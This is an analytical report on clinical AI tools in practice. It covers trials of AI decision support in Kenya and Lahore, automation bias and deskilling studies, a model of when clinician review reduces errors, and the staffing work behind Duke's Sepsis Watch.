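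The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm from events such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 24 and 329. If some clinics see sicker patients, the difference in raw failure rates partly reflects differences between clinics.

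The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds. NPR reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted that the decrease was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, notes from the AI group had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Specific treatments changed much less. Among patients with a fever, officers used antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 145 and 170. The trial also found no clear difference in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* therefore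 has a stronger title than the results justify, because the evidence for better decisions comes mostly from ratings of what officers wrote.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel found the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases, so officers rightly rejecting bad advice does not explain most of the departures from it.

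### How both studies can be right

One study reports fewer errors and the other no significant change in treatment failures. These results are compatible because an error in the notes need not lead to a treatment failure. By the first study's ratings, officers without the tool made a treatment error in more than half of their visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most errors evidently did no harm visible within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better on their own.

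Patients' behaviour can even make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medicine. Presumably, some patients wanted a drug they did not need and were satisfied when they got it.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from a tool that reduced treatment errors by 13%. If failures fell by the same 13%, from 2% to about 1.75%, a trial would need about 130,000 patients to detect the change, according to a rough calculation using the original trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000. By the same calculation, a trial in patients for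 whom treatment fails one time in ten, such as people with more serious illnesses, would need about 25,000, which is still large but much more practical.

Officers in the trial also had less reason to follow the advice. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the larger error reductions in the first study came while Penda was coaching and ranking its officers. The control group may also have been unusually strong, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The trial drew on the same network of officers only days after the first study, so some of the control group had probably used AI Consult for weeks and may have kept habits from it.

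These results do not show that the tool improves patients' health. Both studies could have produced them even if the tool had no effect on treatment failure, and the first study also found no significant difference in how patients felt. The reasons to use the tool are better notes, a low price and no sign of serious harm, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Visits took about 11 minutes in both groups of the trial, unlike in the first study. A clinic could reasonably adopt the tool on these grounds, provided that it did not count on fewer patients coming back ill.

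Both studies used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better. A newer model could detect more problems. In three of the first study's safety reports, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course, including once when an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. But a better model would help less with the alerts that officers already receive and disregard. The panel approved of 92% of the red alerts, but officers fully followed fewer than one in five.

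## The clinician as a check on the AI

Penda's clinical officers often disregarded advice that a panel of doctors considered sound. Clinicians can also accept advice that is wrong. Both mistakes matter because hospitals often rely on human oversight, in which a person can understand, question and override an AI system's output. A clinician who reviews the output will catch some of the AI's errors but will also override some correct outputs, so review can increase the total number of errors.

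### When review reduces errors

The effect of review depends on three numbers: the AI's error rate *e*, the chance *d* that the clinician catches an error, and the chance *o* that the clinician wrongly overrides a correct output. Review removes *e* × *d* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *o* new ones, so it helps only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs from each of two hypothetical systems.

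| | Weaker AI (*e* = 10%, *d* = 60%, *o* = 5%) | Stronger AI (*e* = 3%, *d* = 40%, *o* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 30 |
| Errors the clinician catches | 60 | 12 |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 18 |
| Correct outputs the clinician overrides | 45 | 48.5 |
| Total errors after review | 85 (8.5%) | 66.5 (about 6.7%) |

Review cuts the weaker system's error rate from 10% to 8.5%, but it more than doubles the stronger system's, from 3% to about 6.7%. This increase comes mainly from the clinician overriding correct outputs, and less from the second clinician's lower vigilance. Even a clinician who caught all 30 of the stronger system's errors would add 48.5 new ones. When *d* is 40%, review avoids raising the stronger system's error rate only if the clinician overrides no more than about 1.2% of correct outputs.

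In other words, the clinician has to be at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. That factor is 9 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, about 32 at 3%, and 99 at 1%. As the AI improves, clinicians have to get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but they probably also become less attentive because errors are rarer.

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often unrealistic. Reviewing the stronger system would still be worthwhile if the errors that review removed were, on average, more than about four times as harmful as the ones it added. A clinician who stops a few tenfold overdoses but orders some unnecessary blood tests may well do more good than harm. The condition also assumes that a clinician who spots a wrong output replaces it with a correct one, which is optimistic for difficult diagnoses.

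It is also a comparison with the AI working alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool usually wants to compare it with clinicians working without AI. Clinicians using a tool can do better than they would without it, even if they do worse than the tool would alone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. It lowers *d*, but it also lowers *o*, because a clinician who accepts everything never overrides a correct output. If clinicians always defer, the hospital pays for their review but has the same error rate as the AI alone.

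An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, allows a rough estimate of both numbers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Calculated error rate over the 40 cases |
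|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The suggestions alone were wrong in 30% of these cases. By this calculation, the first two groups did worse than the suggestions alone, and the most experienced radiologists did about one percentage point better. The figures do not apply directly to practice, because the researchers planted far more errors than a system in clinical use would make and no patient depended on the readings. But they show that a reviewer can follow wrong suggestions and depart from right ones in the same session.

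People also defer to other people. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. The difference is scale, because a single program can give the same bad advice to every doctor in a hospital.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large. A reviewer who checks only what the AI flags would miss these cancers.

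The review suggests that the effort needed to check an AI's output explains where AI helps. A radiologist can inspect a flagged spot on an image in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so doctors have no quick way of knowing when to accept it. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies the review covers tested it directly.

### The Lahore trials

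Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences has run two randomised trials of automation bias among physicians who use chatbots. The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

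Three doctors who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. Scores for the physician's first-choice diagnosis were 18.3 points lower with flawed recommendations (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). This difference is not simply the share of cases that physicians got wrong, because a reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks, according to the trial's entry on the registry site MedPath.

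The averages understate the loss when a physician read a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases without planted errors and the physicians who ignored the chatbot. If the cases without planted errors were unaffected, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Flawed advice still affected physicians after the course. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained group.

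Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations, and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to about as large as the whole loss in the first trial.

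Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light probably did more, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three recommendations are wrong. But the trial may overstate how well this kind of warning works, because researchers planted the errors. Three other models can easily disagree with an invented mistake. They are more likely to share the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself, because developers train all four models on similar material, and the light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

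Both trials also have the usual limits of written cases. Someone has already selected the relevant facts, and the physician cannot examine the patient, ask another question or wait to see what happens, any of which might reveal a wrong diagnosis. In these respects the trials may exaggerate the danger. But the physicians in the first trial had more than 12 minutes per case and no interruptions, and doctors on a busy ward might check less. The high rate of errors could also have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice assistant during simulated appointments, which are closer to real practice, and also found a sign of overreliance.

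### Deskilling

Clinicians who rely on the AI may become worse at catching errors. This is called deskilling, and the main evidence for it comes from colonoscopy in Poland. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

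The researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may have been falling anyway. The study covered only six months, so the difference could also be seasonal. Even if AI was the cause, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but become less watchful when the software was off, and they could presumably regain vigilance faster than skill.

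Later research has not settled the question. As of its last literature search in August 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* had found no other study that directly measured unaided performance after exposure to AI. The Penda study hints at the opposite effect, since officers with the tool learned to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts. But the study measured this while the tool was running, so it does not show what the officers would do without it.

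An endoscopist who always has the AI might do better overall despite some deskilling. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, the AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another of 1,058 patients, from 20.3% to 29.1%. The loss of skill would matter during an outage, in a clinic without the software, and whenever the AI misses a growth that only the endoscopist could notice.

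A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for some months, then measure everyone's detection rate without it. In the meantime, hospitals could hold regular sessions without AI, which would let them track their clinicians' unaided detection rates and might help preserve the skill.

### Whether to keep a clinician in the loop

AI alone has often matched or beaten AI with a clinician, which is the strongest reason to doubt the value of review. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have prompted it poorly or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions,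 but the trial did not test these explanations.

A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), used the same cases to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with the clinician. The system and the clinician each assessed the case, and the system then compared the two assessments and commented on where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with conventional resources. Better design therefore seems to have let the clinicians benefit from the AI. But the AI alone averaged 87%, so the trial found no evidence that the clinicians improved on it, although it was too small to rule out a modest difference either way.

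Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a study in *Science* that October, reports that the company's MAI-DxO system outperformed physicians at diagnosis. The system worked through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Another 2026 study in *Science* found a smaller gap on emergency cases. An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of them and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

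In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the 21 physicians in an earlier version of Microsoft's study had no access to textbooks or colleagues, which doctors normally rely on. References did matter, raising the physicians' score by 14 points in the 2026 version, but a gap of 47 points remained between them and Microsoft's system on the hard cases. The objection about colleagues stands, because Microsoft compared its system with individual generalists rather than the specialist teams who would normally see such patients.

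These scores do not show whether a physician should review MAI-DxO's diagnoses, because nobody measured how often physicians would catch its errors or override its correct answers. The system was wrong in 17% of cases, so a reviewer could be useful. If physicians overrode 5% of its correct diagnoses, they would need to catch only about a quarter of the wrong ones to make up for it. But keeping overrides that low may be hard. If the physicians who were tested saw a representative set of the hard cases, they would on their own have misdiagnosed more than half of those the system got right. To review it well, they would have to defer to the system most of the time and still recognise when their own judgement was better.

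A few AI systems already work without a clinician's approval. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system read retinal photographs with no specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases of retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it, which met the targets set with the FDA. In a Utah pilot, an AI system renews prescriptions without a clinician signing off on each one. Renewal is a narrower task than diagnosis, since a clinician has already chosen the drug. The main danger is that the patient does not think to mention something that has changed since then, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys.

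Supporters of such systems can point out that review has drawbacks even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. In Thailand's eye screening, requiring a specialist to approve every result would bring back much of the wait that the AI was meant to remove. A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the AI may also give the hospital false confidence and be blamed when the AI is wrong.

The usual defense of clinician review is that clinicians know things the AI does not. Written cases supply the findings, but in a clinic someone has to notice that the patient is confused or hear the heart murmur, as Vyonne Njeri did in Nairobi. This is a good reason to have a clinician present but a weaker reason to have one approve every output, because the clinician could report the findings and let the AI decide. Review helps when the clinician has relevant information that never reaches the AI, or when a mistake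 is so dangerous that catching a few is worth many unnecessary overrides.

The record of the Epic Sepsis Model is evidence against the argument that clinicians would notice if a model began to fail. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see how many cases it missed overall. Finding that kind of failure requires monitoring results across many patients.

The evidence therefore supports neither relying on a clinician's approval as a safeguard in every case nor removing clinicians from open-ended diagnosis. The simulations measured diagnoses, not whether patients recovered, and nobody knows MAI-DxO's error rate when patients describe their own symptoms badly. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston where patients will interact with the system and physicians will assess them independently. For narrow tasks such as reading retinal photographs,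 a deployer can measure the error rate directly, which makes removing the reviewer easier to justify. The law may require human oversight regardless of these results.

### Designs for review

A hospital that keeps a reviewer can choose a design that makes the reviewer more likely to catch errors or less likely to override correct outputs. One such design is an independent first reading, in which the clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's. In the proposed sepsis treatment procedure, doctors were to do this by writing down a dose first. The first reading gives the clinician regular practice and the hospital a record of every disagreement.

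Everett and colleagues compared clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer with clinicians who saw it first, and found no clear difference in the overall score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Clinicians who follow the AI more closely will score higher when it is right about 87% of the time and lower when it is wrong, as in Lahore, so this result does not mean that the AI should always go first. Answering first did not fully protect clinicians either, because their scores on these decisions fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's answer, though they rose in 52.

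The trial also revealed a problem with the AI's independence when clinicians went first, because their answers were already in the conversation when it made its assessment. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Such repetition makes the AI a poor second opinion, and the simple remedy is to have it finish its own assessment before anyone enters the clinician's. Going first also took clinicians longer, adding about a minute and a half per case, or 15%, among those who followed the instructions.

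Another design adds a second reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram in many European screening programmes, and AI prompts could weaken this arrangement. In the NHS study above, unaided readers missed about 29% of the cancers that the AI also missed. If two such readers make independent mistakes, both will miss about 8%. With prompts, each reader missed about 61%, so on the same assumption both would miss about 37%. The 37% is optimistic, because two readers who see the same misleading prompts will tend to make the same mistakes. At least one reader should therefore look at the images before seeing the AI's marks.

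Selective review concentrates clinicians' attention on the outputs most likely to be wrong or dangerous. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and two read only those the AI scored as highest risk.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
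|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial provides much stronger evidence than the written cases because it followed real patients until their next screening. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it does not show that the extra detection saves lives. Only 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, a difference that could be chance. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. The trial also did not test AI alone, because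 a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

Confidence signals, such as the traffic lights in the second Lahore trial, can also determine which outputs a clinician reviews. The stronger AI from the start of this section makes 30 errors in 1,000 outputs. If a signal flagged 100 outputs as doubtful, and 20 of those were errors, a clinician with the same *d* and *o* as before would catch 8 of the errors and override 4 correct outputs. Total errors would fall from 30 to 26, whereas reviewing all 1,000 outputs would raise them to 66.5.

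The gain depends on the signal being good, and ten unreviewed errors would still reach patients. The hospital could have clinicians check a random sample of the unflagged outputs and have a separate panel judge whether the clinician or the AI was right. It could then estimate *e*, *d* and *o* for itself and find out whether its reviewers were removing more errors than they added.

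## The staff who keep a clinical AI tool working

A hospital that audits its reviewers in this way needs people to draw the samples, fetch the records and convene the panel. A clinical AI tool depends on a lot of similar work, mostly by staff who do not prescribe. The table lists the main roles, though in a small hospital one person may fill several.

| Role | What the person does | What can go wrong without them |
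|---|---|---|
| Relay nurse | Screens alerts, takes them to a doctor and follows up the treatment | Alerts go straight to busy staff, who learn to dismiss them |
| Local expert | Coaches colleagues and passes their complaints to the developers | Staff ignore the tool, or work around its faults without telling anyone |
| Data and IT staff | Keep patient records flowing into the model and test updates | The model scores patients on old or missing data |
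| Clinical owner | Decides what the tool is for, where to set its threshold and when to retire it | Nobody checks that the tool still does its job, as with the ownerless alert rules at Veterans Affairs |
| Clinical safety officer | Keeps the hazard log and reviews changes to the tool or its use | A sensible-looking change brings in a hazard that nobody assessed |
| Manager | Gives the others time for this work and settles disputes between departments | Other duties crowd the work out |

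### Sepsis Watch

The best-documented example is Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier alert there popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. For Sepsis Watch, Duke gave the alerts to its rapid response nurses, who normally respond when a patient anywhere in the hospital suddenly gets worse.

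Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, a deep learning model estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Every five minutes, a separate set of rules identified patients who already met the hospital's criteria for sepsis. A nurse with a tablet saw high-risk patients on red cards and patients who met the criteria on black cards, and called the emergency doctor about each one. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse tracked the required tests and drugs over the next six hours. Duke did not allow the nurse to diagnose or treat sepsis independently.

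The sepsis tool that Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues describe in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of one person's work, not counting students and trainees. Data staff ran the system silently for three months and corrected for changes in how the hospital formatted its data. After launch, the innovation team that built the system remained responsible for it, although the team usually handed projects over after a year. During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time, which means it was down for about 29 hours. In one of the four interruptions, the data stopped updating, which a nurse looking at the tablet might easily miss.

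Duke also created a full-time job for someone to work with front-line staff and the departments involved. A committee of doctors, nurses, managers and IT staff met monthly to decide on changes. At first, for example, the rapid response nurse passed messages to a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The committee had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly, so that one fewer person could forget to pass on the message.

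### How the nurses turned scores into treatment

Madeleine Clare Elish, an independently funded anthropologist, studied the project through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call much of what the nurses did "repair work". The new tool had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses had to mend them before anyone would act on a score.

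The rapid response nurses had rarely dealt with emergency doctors before, and now they were calling them about patients the nurses had not seen. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

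So the nurses began reading the patient's chart before they called, a step the designers had not planned. They could then give the doctor clinical reasons for concern instead of reporting a colour on a screen. Assessing patients from records took skill, because nurses usually do it in person.

The work also took tact. Doctors felt that the tool was overriding them, according to MIT Better World's *At MIT Sloan, Examining How AI Is and Isn't Improving Health Care*, and the nurses worked to protect the doctors' authority to decide. The nurses also used what they knew of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. A call during a resuscitation would probably achieve little, however good the tool's score.

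### Why the work was hard to see

Duke's weekly reports on Sepsis Watch had eight measures. Four covered the number and timing of patients in the app, and four covered whether patients received the recommended tests and antibiotics. None covered the time nurses spent on the telephone or reading charts, which they did in a different program. The app also didn't distinguish a good call from a bad one if the patient ended up on the same list.

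Elish and Watkins give a cultural explanation, arguing that people in AI value design and theory, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", above the daily labour of making a system function. The two explanations fit together, since people tend to measure what they value. Research on AI has a similar gap. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of AI in clinical use and found that they often focused on performance figures and neglected clinicians' experience.

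This matters for safety because managers can easily cut work that appears in no report, and another hospital that buys the model may not know to budget for the work.

### Whether patients did better

Duke registered a study comparing patients before and after the launch. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 participants and an end date of July 2019. The main outcome was compliance with the sepsis "bundle", a set of tests and treatments that US hospitals must report on under the federal SEP-1 measure. In the six months before the comparison, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received the three main items within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Sendak and colleagues considered randomising but worried that staff trained for one group would carry their habits over to the other.

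The published results are mostly headlines:

- NIH's *Solving Sepsis*, the abstract of a grant application to expand the system, reports that compliance rose by 12% for the three-hour bundle and 18% for the six-hour one. Deaths fell by 15% in severe sepsis and 22% in septic shock.
- Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025), from the team that built Sepsis Watch, reports an 89% rise in compliance since 2018 and a 27% fall in deaths relative to the number expected.
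- The same team's *Impact Report* (2026) puts the fall in deaths at 25%.

These figures may cover different periods and measures, so they do not necessarily conflict. At the earlier death rate, a 25% fall would mean about 60 fewer deaths a year. But Duke's two summaries describe no comparison group, and sepsis care could have improved for other reasons. If the nurses' calls led doctors to test more people, the hospital would have counted more mild cases, and the death rate would have fallen even if no fewer patients died.

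Better compliance with the sepsis bundle is also weak evidence of lives saved. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 studies and found no moderate- or high-level evidence that compliance was associated with lower mortality.

Studies elsewhere give some support to the relay itself. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a different model. Nurses reported telling the doctor in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Nurses may have been more likely to speak up about patients who were obviously ill, so this does not prove that telling the doctor made the difference. Arkansas HIMSS's *Sepsis Case Study* (2024) describes a health system that gave one nurse the sole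 job of screening sepsis alerts remotely. Units with this nurse did almost seven times as many screenings as other units, and their bundle performance was four times better, but these were pilot units and may have differed in other ways.

### After the pilot

Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in 2019 and launched a second version at one of them, Duke Regional, in June 2024. That version sent 614 pages in its first 60 days, about ten a day.

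In May 2025 the same team launched a tool that warns of any kind of deterioration in patients on certain wards. The tool pages a nurse, which happens about 12 times a day at the main hospital. The nurses there had the developers lengthen the pause between repeat pages from four hours to six and exclude patients who were receiving only comfort care. At Duke Raleigh, the official procedure is now that the nurse first reads the chart and then visits the bedside. This procedure includes a step that nurses improvised in 2018. At Duke Regional, the team planned to set the alert thresholds partly by how many patients the nurses could handle.

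In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model outside Duke, on data from Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Duke's team considers the results impressive but says they took months of collaboration and data preparation. The team also says that the AI accounts for only about 15% of what makes a deployment succeed, but it gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as rhetorical.

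### A triage tool in NHS general practice

*Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a tool for sorting patients' requests at several British general practices. Patients fill in an online questionnaire, and the software, which is mostly hand-written rules, suggests who should deal with the request, how, and how urgently. Up to five people may handle a request, from the patient to the clinician who finally responds.

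The developer had worked mainly with busy practices where doctors took turns on a triage team. Other practices gave triage to non-medical clinical staff, or to administrators with clinical support, and the software suited them less well. Some practices hardly used it. A local expert at each site might have reported the mismatch earlier, but delays had pushed the launch from spring 2023 to late autumn, just before the winter rush.

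The evaluation also found work that nobody had planned. To prepare for the AI, the practices replaced urgency labels such as "3-day" with words such as "soon". The share of patients in each category shifted significantly before the algorithm had made any suggestions, and the change also affected the staff who book appointments. The developer had also updated some questionnaires but not the matching rules, because updating the rules required testing. Wilson and colleagues found possible time savings at some practices but no evidence of more accurate triage.

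### Hospitals with fewer staff

Duke already had rapid response nurses, data engineers and an innovation team. A hospital that had to create the nursing role would need at least four full-time nurses to cover one post day and night. Running a model can be very cheap by comparison. Duke's software for sorting patients' messages in one specialty costs $8 to $10 a month, though nurses still have to handle the messages.

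Poorer hospitals therefore save little when models become cheaper, and they have less evidence to guide them. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 91% of evaluations of clinical AI took place in hospitals or specialist care, and all of them in high-income countries. The paper argues that clinicians' time is often the scarcest resource in poorer countries, so even an accurate tool may do harm there if it adds checking work.

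Sharing experts is one remedy. Duke helps run the Health AI Partnership, which gives technical help to providers in underserved communities, though its first group included only five health systems. A shared expert can help a clinic choose a tool and test it on local data, but the clinic still needs its own staff who know which doctor to call and when.

### Production pressure, turnover and reorganisation

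Production pressure, the push to treat more patients with the same staff, could lead to the drift towards the edge of safety that Rasmussen described. Sepsis Watch put about 21 patients a day on the nurse's list. If reading the chart and making the call takes ten minutes per patient, the list takes three and a half hours a day, on top of tracking treatment and attending emergencies. A nurse who skipped the charts would save half of that time, and on most days nothing bad would happen. A second tool with its own alerts would make skipping them even more tempting.

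In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that AI raises the risk of burnout when hospitals add it without redesigning the work around it. Burnout leads to turnover, and when a nurse leaves, the hospital loses knowledge that was never written down. Sepsis Watch's first users had one-to-one training during their shifts, which a hospital may not repeat for people who join years later. Duke's innovation team says its recruits need about 18 months to become fully productive. It also warns that absorbing the team into a larger department, or changing whom it reports to, would break the relationships with clinicians that its tools depend on. The team has an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible because a ward nurse with a complaint needs to know whom to call.

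Time saved by AI can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a tool cuts a ten-minute task to six minutes, including two minutes to check the output. If a manager sees only that the software takes four minutes and schedules 15 tasks an hour instead of ten, staff can keep up only by not checking. The time saved per task can also be small. One Duke tool summarizes patients' social needs when they leave hospital, and Duke estimates that it saves a team 975 hours a year. That is two or three minutes per summary, so a careful check could use up much of the saving.

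Spending the saved time on more patients is sometimes right, since waiting can also harm people. After Duke introduced its message-sorting software, the average reply time fell from about three days to one. A clinic with a backlog like that might reasonably use most of the saved time to clear it. But Wilson and colleagues ask whether such tools improve care or hide a shortage of staff, and patients who are seen promptly may not notice when decisions get worse. Managers can guard against this by scheduling time for checking as part of the task.

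### Whether needing this much help is a design fault

Some engineers would say that a tool is bad if it needs a nurse to interpret it, a liaison to explain it and a committee to adjust it, and for part of the work at Duke they would be right. The nurses kept paper notes alongside the first version of the app, which allowed comments only when a patient moved between lists and limited them to 80 characters. The second version allowed comments of up to 200 characters on every patient. Sendak and colleagues also chose a model that could not explain its output, arguing that doctors did not need explanations, so the nurses had to find reasons in the chart. Duke plans to add likely clinical problems to each page sent by its newer deterioration tool, which suggests that the nurses would have benefited from more help from the software.

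AI may also take over some of the chart reading. Duke's Scout, which searches and summarises patient records, cut the time clinicians spent on record tasks by 40% in a randomised crossover trial, with no meaningful loss of quality. Duke is licensing Scout to other health systems, so it has a stake in the result.

Other parts of the work would remain even if the software were perfect. Duke's clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis treatment came from poor follow-up, not missed diagnoses. Someone has to make sure that the antibiotics a doctor ordered reach the patient, whether or not an AI flagged the case.

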